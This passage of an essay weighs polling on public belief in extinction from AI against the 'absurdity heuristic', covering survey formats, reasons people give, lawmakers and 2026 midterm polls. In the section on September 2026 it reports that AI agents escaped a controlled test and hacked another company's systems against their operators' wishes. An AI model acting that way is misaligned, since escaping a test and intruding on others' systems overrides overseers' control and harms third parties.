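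Experts also find it hard to give probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get them from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists felt uneasy with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space their marks on it partly for looks. When the researchers asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics instead, they found this very hard because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. It would be even harder to do this for human extinction, which has no previous cases.

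Researchers can test which question format works best for rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths by lightning or by a falling fridge. Karger said in 2024 that a team led by Pavel Atanasov had begun a large experiment to do this. Some formats were producing more accurate answers, but the team had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts, and he wasn't sure the result would last. A format that works for lightning also might not work for extinction, because a person can be good at judging the frequency of familiar accidents and still have no idea about AI.

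The institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had blamed percentages replied that even a much smaller effect could be huge. If the change lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 260,000. This is a reason to be cautious about using specialists' percentages to judge whether the public's are too high.

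### Neither settled belief nor settled dismissal

The argument against the absurdity theory assumes that people who dismiss extinction by AI will reveal it in a survey, and that few do. The prediction that most people will dismiss it fails when they answer in percentages. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15%, so fewer than half of adults can have answered 1% or less. The prediction does much better when people answer in odds, since at least half of the graduates put the chance at 1 in 30 million or lower, and most people would call a danger that remote not worth considering.

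The estimates depend on the question format, so no single result can be treated as the public's real belief. A critic of the theory might cite 15% or 2%, but a second questionnaire can bring the estimate close to zero. The 1 in 30 million that a defender might cite came just after the questionnaire had suggested numbers of that size. Many people probably have no fixed probability in mind and make one up when asked. In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Yet on a scale from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure", the most common answer was "I am totally sure".

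The ratio between the median for AI and the median for all causes changed less with the question format than the medians themselves did. The AI median was 40% of the total when the graduates gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. Odds gave them an easy way to write a tiny number. If they had found AI especially absurd, one would expect its median to fall proportionally further than the total, but it fell slightly less. This counts against the idea that people find AI sillier than other ways for humanity to end, but not against Yudkowsky's broader suspicion that they give almost no chance to any extinction because they have never seen one.

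The verbal answers have been much steadier than the probabilities, and a critic could reasonably argue that this makes them better evidence. YouGov's 46% figure for concern about AI barely moved in three years. But percentages are also fairly steady when researchers keep asking for percentages. The median for extinction over roughly the next century was 5% in the 2018 survey and 5% again among the institute's graduates. A four-point scale of concern also cannot show a change by a factor of 750,000.

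The share of people who chose the lowest answers is a fairer comparison. When asked for a percentage, 13% of adults gave AI no chance of causing extinction, close to the 10% who had told YouGov it was impossible. When graduates were given odds and examples of rare events, at least half gave it almost no chance. But verbal answers can shift by as much, since 66% chose "not at all likely" when Rethink Priorities made that the lowest option, in a question that probably covered only 10 years.

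The concern figure may still be more robust than either, since people can worry about a danger they think very unlikely. Researchers could test this by asking YouGov's question immediately after the lightning example. If concern stayed near 46%, it would not depend on people believing the chance is large. If it fell sharply, much of the steadiness in YouGov's figures would be because its polls never asked people to compare extinction with anything rare.

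## Who rejects the risk, and what reasons they give

The absurdity heuristic is meant to explain why people dismiss things, so it should appear in the reasons people give for rejecting the danger from AI. Pollsters rarely ask for those reasons, but Rethink Priorities did in 2023, after testing how Americans responded to a well-known public statement about AI and extinction.

The Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

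### Agreeing and supporting

Rethink Priorities showed the statement to the 2,407 US adults in its June 2023 poll. It asked whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied which question came first. It estimated that 59% of US adults would agree with the statement, 26% would disagree and 12% would be neutral. It also estimated that 58% would support it, 22% would oppose it and 18% would be neutral.

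At least 4% of adults would therefore disagree with the statement without opposing it. Someone can think the comparison with nuclear war is wrong and still not object to the effort the signatories want.

The answers don't cleanly separate people who believe in the danger from people who don't. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might agree with the statement because they consider even that far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% might disagree because nuclear war seems more urgent. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a poll gives them, so the 59% may be a little high.

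Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The students' answers partly fit Rethink Priorities' result, in which adults aged 18 to 24 disagreed more than any other age group, though a majority of them still supported the statement.

### What the disagreers wrote

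For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of 1,101 Americans, again through Prolific, and asked them to explain their answers briefly. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and one comment could count under several reasons.

| Reason | Share of the 342 disagreers | How it treats the danger |
|---|---|---|
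| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Ranks it lower |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | Denies it, often without saying why |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Puts it later |
| Humans would stay in control | 8.8% | Argues against it |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Mixed |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | Argues against it |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Treats it as absurd |
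| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Argues against it |

The most common reason for disagreeing was that something else mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Many of these people were responding to the statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, so a statement without it might have drawn fewer such comments. But people also brought up dangers that the statement didn't mention, especially climate change. Younger people who disagreed gave this kind of reason much more often than older ones (43.3% vs. 27.8%), which probably reflects how much young people worry about the climate.

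People who thought AI was not yet a threat often pointed to the technology they knew. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. The researchers found it striking that many people took AI's present weakness as enough reason not to worry now, without explaining why it would stay weak or why there would be time to react later. This reasoning is closer to normalcy bias than to dismissing the risk as absurd.

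About half of disagreers gave at least one of these reasons (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%, subtracting the 7.9% who gave both). Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) gives 7.9% as the share who said AI was not yet a threat, but that figure counts only those who gave both reasons. Not everyone in this half accepted that AI could cause extinction. One person expected no such threat within the next century, and many didn't say whether AI could. Still, they objected to the danger's rank or timing, as the ranking prediction would lead us to expect.

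Fewer people argued that AI could not cause human extinction. They wrote that AI does only what people program it to do, or that it would have no reason to take over because it has no emotions. One admitted to not understanding AI well and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. Rethink Priorities thinks that many of the claims about control rest on misunderstandings of how AI works. Some of these arguments may still come from the absurdity heuristic. Yudkowsky listed thinking machines among the things that people find absurd, and someone who reasons that a computer could never be intelligent enough to be dangerous may just be comparing AI with the computers they have owned.

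Only the comments about science fiction clearly look like dismissals of the risk as absurd. About ten of the 342 people who disagreed made one, including a respondent who thought that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". These ten or so people would correspond to less than 1% of all adults.

The flat denials are harder to classify, because a person who writes only that AI won't cause extinction may find the idea laughable or may have thought about it for years. Some of these respondents did take AI seriously in other ways, including one who was more afraid of governments using it against their own people.

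### How many adults reject extinction outright

If 26% of adults disagreed and 23.4% of disagreers denied that AI would cause extinction, then about 6% of adults disagreed for that reason. This estimate is rough, partly because the two percentages come from different samples. In the follow-up, 31% disagreed, which would raise the estimate to about 7%. Rethink Priorities also did not weight the follow-up to match the population, and half of the disagreers were 30 or younger. Older disagreers were more likely to deny extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), so a sample with more older people would probably have produced a higher figure. Among the older half, denying extinction was about as common as naming other priorities.

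The researchers also counted only what people wrote explicitly. They did not count a comment that AI was nothing to worry about as denying extinction, although the person who wrote it presumably would deny it. And they did not classify comments from people who agreed with the statement or were neutral, some of whom may doubt that AI could kill everyone.

A more generous count would also include everyone who said that humans would stay in control, that AI was incapable or had no body, or that the fear came from films. Since some people may have given more than one of these reasons, the total is at most 41% of those who disagreed, or about 11% of adults. That is close to the one in ten who told YouGov that extinction by AI was impossible, though the two polls may have picked out different people.

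### Reasons and causes

These counts rely on people's own explanations, which Rethink Priorities warns may be rationalisations. The absurdity heuristic is supposed to be a quick reaction that comes before any reasons, so someone who found the idea absurd and then had to fill in a text box would probably write something more respectable than "that sounds silly". The scarcity of science-fiction comments is therefore weak evidence that few people reacted that way.

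Researchers could rebut the reasons people give to learn more about whether those reasons lead them to reject the risk. Someone might say that AI will always obey its programmers, then read an explanation of why it might not. If they become more worried, that belief was probably part of why they rejected the risk, but it probably wasn't if they move on to a different objection. Rethink Priorities proposed experiments on correcting such misconceptions.

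In the Harvard study, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 listeners who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk within about an hour and none lowered it. This is evidence against a deep-seated sense that the idea is absurd, but these people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who find the idea ridiculous presumably did not come. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement.

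### Private belief and public talk

A defender of the theory could reply that ordinary people may privately believe in the danger but say little about it in public because officials, journalists and experts treat it as silly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of the belief and then treat it as shameful too, which is one way this dismissal could arise.

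This defence changes the theory, because Yudkowsky described a shortcut that people in general use, which should affect voters as well as officials. If only officials scoff, the likelier reason is concern for their reputation, which is what the Practical Ethics blog meant by social silliness.

If people hid the belief because they thought others would laugh, they would probably underestimate how many others share it, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) draws on a body of research about this in climate policy, but there is very little on AI extinction. The guesses that Elsey and Moss collected in April 2023 may be the only direct evidence, and they count against this defence, since Americans on average thought the belief about twice as common as it was. One question can't settle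 the matter, especially as it was about the population and not about officials or the press. People can also think a belief is common and still be embarrassed to hold it, as some are with astrology.

Experts as a group do not dismiss the danger. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The public's median in Rethink Priorities' poll was three times as high, although that question covered only extinction and set a deadline of 2100. But some researchers thought the question was unserious. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without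 specifying a mechanism. His reason for dismissing the question is that nobody can assess a risk without knowing how the harm would come about.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with work on AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The absurdity heuristic could explain this if the idea seems less strange as people become familiar with it, but people who already find the danger plausible may also be more likely to read about it. In the Harvard audience, by contrast, familiarity made no clear difference to the estimates people gave before the talk.

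### Lawmakers

There is little data on what politicians privately think. YouGov surveyed 108 British members of parliament in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. The published summary covers topics such as jobs, fairness and disinformation, but not extinction.

The best evidence of social pressure comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It asks British lawmakers to sign a statement about AI that mentions extinction. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staffers and MPs who saw an early version all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word. But about one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed by May 2025 signed, according to her *What We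 Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). By May 2026, 125 had signed. lgonza, who belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, co-wrote an assessment that puts the success rate after a meeting at nearly one in two. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters in July 2026.

García Martínez says that the first supporters were the hardest to win because taking a stance seemed riskier to them, and that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 had signed. This suggests that fear of ridicule held some lawmakers back, since other people's signatures should matter less to someone who finds the idea itself absurd. But signatures are also evidence that colleagues have checked a claim, so later signers may have become more convinced of the risk as well as less afraid of ridicule.

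These numbers are limited evidence of what lawmakers think. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and the signatories are only about 9% of British parliamentarians, counting the devolved legislatures. The statement is also easier to sign because it says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads *have stated* that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. García Martínez adds that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that her idea is stupid. The objections that did come up were much like the public's, and included claims that technology bosses were hyping their products and that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks.

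Some politicians now speak publicly about the risk, which the advocates feared nobody would do. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", though he thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. Such statements are rare in the US Congress. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger had one AI model collect members' public remarks and another score them. About 20 members appeared to take seriously artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, and several of those spoke only of losing a race with China. The model found no substantial remarks about AI from 151 members. Automated scoring is noisy, and a politician who says nothing about extinction may find the idea absurd, fear looking absurd or never have thought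 about it.

The closest thing to a comparison of private and public views is an anonymous survey of American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). In it, 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. The institute also found strong agreement that regulation should be mandatory, but noted that this had not led to broad public calls for it. The social defence predicts this gap, but professionals may also keep quiet about regulation because of their employers or their politics. And 10 million deaths, about one person in 800, is far from extinction. No comparable survey of journalists seems to exist.

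## Whether AI extinction was still an unfamiliar idea

A defender of the absurdity heuristic can argue that these poll results don't count against the theory. The heuristic makes people doubt what is unlike anything they know. By 2023, Americans had seen many films in which machines turn on their makers, ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and prominent researchers were warning of extinction. The idea of AI extinction may have been familiar even though the event had no precedent, in which case the polls began too late to detect the heuristic's effect.

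This defence is reasonable, but it can easily make the theory unfalsifiable. The defender can attribute worry about AI to the idea being familiar and laughter to it seeming absurd, so no poll could count against the theory. To avoid this, the defender has to measure familiarity independently of worry and show that people unfamiliar with the danger do dismiss it.

Films are an awkward basis for the defence. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, but Yudkowsky still put thinking machines on his list of absurd-sounding things in 2007, and the Practical Ethics post grouped machine intelligence with demon summoning a few years later. If films made the idea too familiar for the heuristic to apply, they did so before either author wrote, and the theory was wrong about one of its main examples. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that films help audiences imagine losing control of AI but can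 also leave the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. In that case, an idea could be both familiar and silly. Pollsters don't seem to have asked respondents which of these films they have seen, so the question remains open.

News and expert warnings are easier to test, because they increased at known times and some pollsters asked people how much they had heard.

### Before ChatGPT

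The best early evidence is a Monmouth University telephone poll of a random sample of 1,005 US adults in the spring of 2015. Thirty percent had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". After interviewers explained it, only 12% said they had heard a lot about recent developments, and 35% had heard nothing. Yet 44% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 27% were not at all worried.

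Monmouth also broke the answers down by how much people had heard.

| Heard about recent AI developments | Share of sample | Very or somewhat worried | Not at all worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 12% | 44% | 35% |
| A little | 53% | 42% | 25% |
| Nothing | 35% | 47% | 27% |

The people in the last row were slightly more worried than the others, though they should have been the least worried if unfamiliarity made people dismiss the danger. The differences are small enough to be chance, since only about 120 people had heard a lot. The people in the last row may well have seen the films, and they had also just answered questions about armed drones and machines that monitor nuclear power plants, which may have alarmed them. Still, the dismissal prediction should be most accurate for this group, and only about a quarter of them gave the lowest answer.

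Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The share who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled, to 35%. Worry rose 11 points to 55%, and the share not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%. The polls' margins of error, 3.1 and 5.7 points, combine to about 6.5, so the rise in worry is unlikely to be due to chance.

The people who had heard more about AI weren't the more worried ones, so the rise in both awareness and worry supports the defence less than it first appears to. If each group in the table had kept its 2015 level of worry while the group sizes changed to those of 2023, the total would have been 0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47, or about 43%, slightly lower than in 2015. The whole rise must therefore have happened within the groups. Monmouth University also found in 2023 that worry was similar among people who had heard a lot about AI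 and those who had heard little or nothing.

The age breakdown shows the same pattern. Adults under 35 were more likely than average to have heard a lot about AI (45%), but only 46% were worried, compared with 55% of those aged 35 to 54 and 61% of those 55 and over. Monmouth described worry as decreasing with age in its release, but these figures average out to the reported total of 55%, so the mistake is evidently in the description, not the figures.

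General pessimism about AI is even older. In 1987 another pollster, Cambridge Reports, found that 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Monmouth asked the same question and got 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023.

### The British lists

British polls from before ChatGPT had similar results when people rated AI by itself. In a March 2016 YouGov survey for the British Science Association, 36% saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). That September, YouGov asked 1,581 adults to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". YouGov's article at the time did not mention AI. *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (Field, 2016), an entry in a catalogue of British polls on religion,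 gives the September poll's dates and sample size.

YouGov asked again in January 2022 and in 2023, and each time also asked whether the government should make contingency plans for the threat.

| British poll | Chose robots or AI as a likely cause | Wanted government plans for it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 5% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 17% | 64% |

Support for AI plans rose by 16 points before ChatGPT existed. Some of that may reflect more support for planning in general after covid, since support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points, but YouGov found that the change for AI was the largest for any threat. Between 2022 and 2023, support for AI plans rose by another 21 points, while support for plans against asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics and climate change rose by between one and five, so something specific to AI had changed.

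ChatGPT's release and the expert warnings both came between the last two polls, so the figures can't separate their effects. The dates in *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2023) show that YouGov interviewed its 2,076 respondents just after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The statement was still in the news, so the 17% may partly reflect a brief peak of attention.

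Although AI had become more prominent among the possible causes of human extinction, Britons did not become more pessimistic about human survival in general. YouGov (2023) reports that about one in ten thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime, as in the previous year. Only 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, compared with 52% who thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

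An idea can be familiar because people recognise it or, in a stronger sense, because they think of it unprompted. Only 9% of Britons named AI or robots when Rethink Priorities (2024) gave them no list. Trippenbach and colleagues add that few people have ever searched online for "AI extinction", even after the open letters and summits. So by 2024 most people probably recognised the idea but seldom thought of it. Recognition is enough to weaken the absurdity heuristic, which depends on whether a claim resembles anything known, but the availability heuristic depends on what people recall.

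### Americans' concern since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable polls over several years are rare. YouGov has the longest series on AI and extinction, having repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The last column of the table shows answers to a separate question about AI's future effects on society, where YouGov reported them for the same poll.

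| Dates | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Expected AI to affect society negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% | |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 46% | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% | |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 15% | 39% | 42% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | | 36% | 34% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 37% | 40% |
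| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 45% | |

Concern fell by ten points in about 20 months and then recovered, so the first and last totals are nearly equal. Most changes from one poll to the next are small enough to be chance, but the overall fall is not. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce with two samples of this size.

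Growing familiarity can't explain the fall. People presumably heard more about AI over those 20 months, and nobody forgets an idea so completely that it becomes unfamiliar again. The expert warnings also had no visible effect. The Center for AI Safety published its statement between the April and November polls of 2023, and the November figure in YouGov (2023) is three points lower than April's. Availability explains the fall better, because an idea that people still recognise can drop out of the news and come to mind less readily.

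The recovery in 2025 seems to be part of a general turn against AI. Between March and June, according to YouGov (2025), the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose by about five points. Expectations of AI's effect on society also became more negative. Concern about extinction may therefore owe a good deal to people's general feelings about AI, which can change even if they learn nothing new about extinction.

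Even when concern was lowest, few people chose the answer closest to dismissal. YouGov (2024) found that 19% were not at all concerned in March 2024, and YouGov (2025) found that 22% were a year later. Most people who stopped expressing concern did not move to the "not at all concerned" answer.

YouGov's 41% figure from early 2026 doesn't belong in this series because it is for "a technology" ending the human race, not AI specifically. Placing it between the last two rows would show a dip that doesn't appear in the results for the question about AI.

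A second long series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks a random-sample panel how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The question doesn't mention extinction, but the jump came at about the same time as the rises in Monmouth's figures and on the British list.

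These three rises are the best evidence for the defence. If strangeness wears off after a first real encounter, worry should rise once, when ChatGPT arrives, and then level off, as it does in Pew's figures. But for the defence to hold, few people should have been worried before then, and Monmouth had found 44% worried eight years before, when 30% of Americans didn't know the term.

### September 2026

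In the summer before the September 2026 polls, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and The Blaze reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him.

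In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and someone can hear that companies want a slowdown without hearing anything about extinction. Still, this poll measured exposure directly, which most of the polls did not.

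The 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% from that month and YouGov's 45% from the spring doesn't show how much the news raised concern, because the questions differed. If moderates fell between liberals and conservatives, YouGov's own September total was below 61%, a rise of less than 16 points since the spring. At least 12 of the 28 points would then have some other cause. The Politico and ABC polls can't extend the series either, because their questions were about levels of risk.

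Growing familiarity also doesn't easily explain the YouGov figures. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The share of liberals has since risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives has not risen. News that made the idea less strange should have affected both groups, unless conservatives saw much less of it. Politics seems a more likely reason, since Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and President Trump had rejected the idea of a ban. However, Trump's ally Steve Bannon has also called for federal action.

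Even if a poll with identical wording showed a jump in concern after that summer, the cause would be uncertain. In the break-in, AI agents acted against the wishes of the people running them. It was far from a catastrophe, but it gave people a partial precedent, and the theory predicts that precedents raise concern. The jump could also come from the experts' warnings or the amount of coverage, which arrived within the same few months. General opinion of AI moved little in the last of those months. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that may be chance.

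### People who know AI better

If the defence is right, people who know AI well should also be more concerned than people who don't. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users weren't just more anxious about everything.

Using the tools may have made powerful AI easier to believe in. But in April 2023 the frequent users were early adopters, and people who follow AI closely are likely both to try the tools and to read the warnings. Age may also explain part of the gap. Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after they began using AI, or by running an experiment that gave randomly chosen people access.

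Many non-users may also have had no opinion about the danger, so their low concern doesn't mean that they dismissed it. When YouGov asked the same people about a pause in AI development, frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure. Answers to the 2026 question about "a technology" also suggest that familiarity can reduce uncertainty. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, 51% were not and 6% had no opinion. In the whole sample, 41% were concerned, 45% were not and 14% had no opinion. People with industry experience were more likely to have a view, but most of the difference was in the share who were unconcerned.

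The gap in concern by self-rated knowledge is similar to the gap by AI use. In late 2024, YouGov found that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But only 12% of the sample, or about 130 people, claimed that much knowledge, so the 49% could easily be off by nine points. Bogus respondents also tend to claim a great deal of knowledge. In YouGov's March 2024 poll, 20% of adults under 30 claimed it, compared with only 7% of older adults.

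In Monmouth's 2015 poll, by contrast, people more familiar with technology in general were less worried about AI threatening human existence. The share who were worried was 36% among people who relied on technology a great deal in daily life and 56% among those who did not rely on it at all. Education probably explains part of this difference, since only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people with no more than a high school education.

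Having heard of AI is no longer a very useful measure of familiarity. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 95% of US adults had heard at least a little about it, so there is almost nobody to compare them with.

### Changing what people have heard

The clearest way to test whether familiarity causes concern is to change how familiar people are with the idea. Kestin and Soares came close to this with a survey at Harvard in March 2026, given before and after an event that combined a talk by Soares with counterarguments and audience questions. They also asked how much people had heard before that day about arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a question national pollsters have neglected.

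About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people crossing the 60% line can move the median by a whole range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

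The less people had heard beforehand, the more their estimates rose.

| Had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what the defence predicts, since newcomers were the least used to the idea and growing familiar with it could change their views the most. But they had also heard the fewest arguments for it, and a good argument should move people who haven't met it before, whether or not they ever found its conclusion absurd. The newcomers in Kestin and Soares's audience also didn't start out clearly more sceptical than the others, although the theory predicts low estimates from people new to the idea.

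The study has other limits besides its self-selected audience, most of which the two authors acknowledge. Everyone surveyed heard the talk, so there is no comparison group. After listening for an hour, some people may have raised their answers because the speaker wanted them to, though the poll was anonymous. A survey taken as people leave the hall can't show whether the change lasted.

The Existential Risk Observatory has studied how media items about AI and extinction affect American and Dutch audiences. Its studies reach people who would never go to a talk on the subject, so they are a better guide to the general public. But people who name AI as a cause of extinction just after reading an article about it may only be repeating what is freshest in memory. To show a lasting effect on belief, researchers would have to ask again weeks later, without reminding people of the article, and compare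 their answers with those of people who had read about something else.

Neither kind of study separates the effect of familiarity from that of persuasion. An experiment could do so by showing one group a film scene in which machines wipe out humanity, a second group the experts' arguments, and a third group neither. If the film raised concern as much as the arguments did, familiarity with the idea would be enough to explain the increase. If only the arguments raised concern, people would have been responding to reasons, and the defence would be much less convincing.

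## Belief in the risk and its place among priorities

The priority prediction is that people who accept the danger from AI will still not treat it as something to act on. The Argument, an American magazine, seems to have found this in its poll of registered voters around the start of June 2026. Jain reports that 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled called extinction likely and left AI off their list.

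Among voters who thought extinction likely, that is 25/27, or about 93%. The other combinations follow from the three published figures.

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The poll doesn't show that a quarter of voters "don't care", despite the magazine's headline. As with the lists of extinction causes, limiting how many answers people can choose hides their lower-ranked worries. If every voter ranked AI third, just behind the cost of living and health care, nobody would name it.

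The table also shows that voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI. About 7% of them did (2/27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4/73), and rounding or chance could account for the difference. The limit doesn't explain this similarity, because both groups had the same two choices. About two-thirds of the people who named AI did not call extinction likely, so many of them were presumably thinking about jobs or some other effect of AI.

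### AI in the midterm elections

Far more people call AI important when they can name more issues. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026, before the November midterm elections. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, while 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war in Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so people named more than three of the five issues on average.

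If people had cut those lists to two issues at random, about 21% would still have named AI (35 × 2/3.37), well above 6%. Some of the remaining difference may be due to the four months between the polls, when rogue AI agents were in the news. The rest is probably because AI is seldom near the top, even for people who consider it important. AP-NORC's format would also lower the 93%. If people who expected extinction named AI only as often as adults in general, 65% of them would leave it out.

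Even the economy gets only about half as much support when voters can name just one issue. Pew Research Center found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In the Associated Press's election poll, only about four in ten called it the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*). That left roughly 30% for all other issues combined.

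AI ranks somewhere in the middle as a subject for legislation. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that AP-NORC found around four in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to prioritise new laws regulating AI. About as many wanted it to investigate the Trump administration, while eight in ten wanted lower living costs.

The location of data centers may have been the AI issue that mattered most in the campaign. More than half of voters in the exit polls called AI data centers a major factor, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both won, had made data centers central to their campaigns.

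### Support for action

Most people favour regulating AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said very important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

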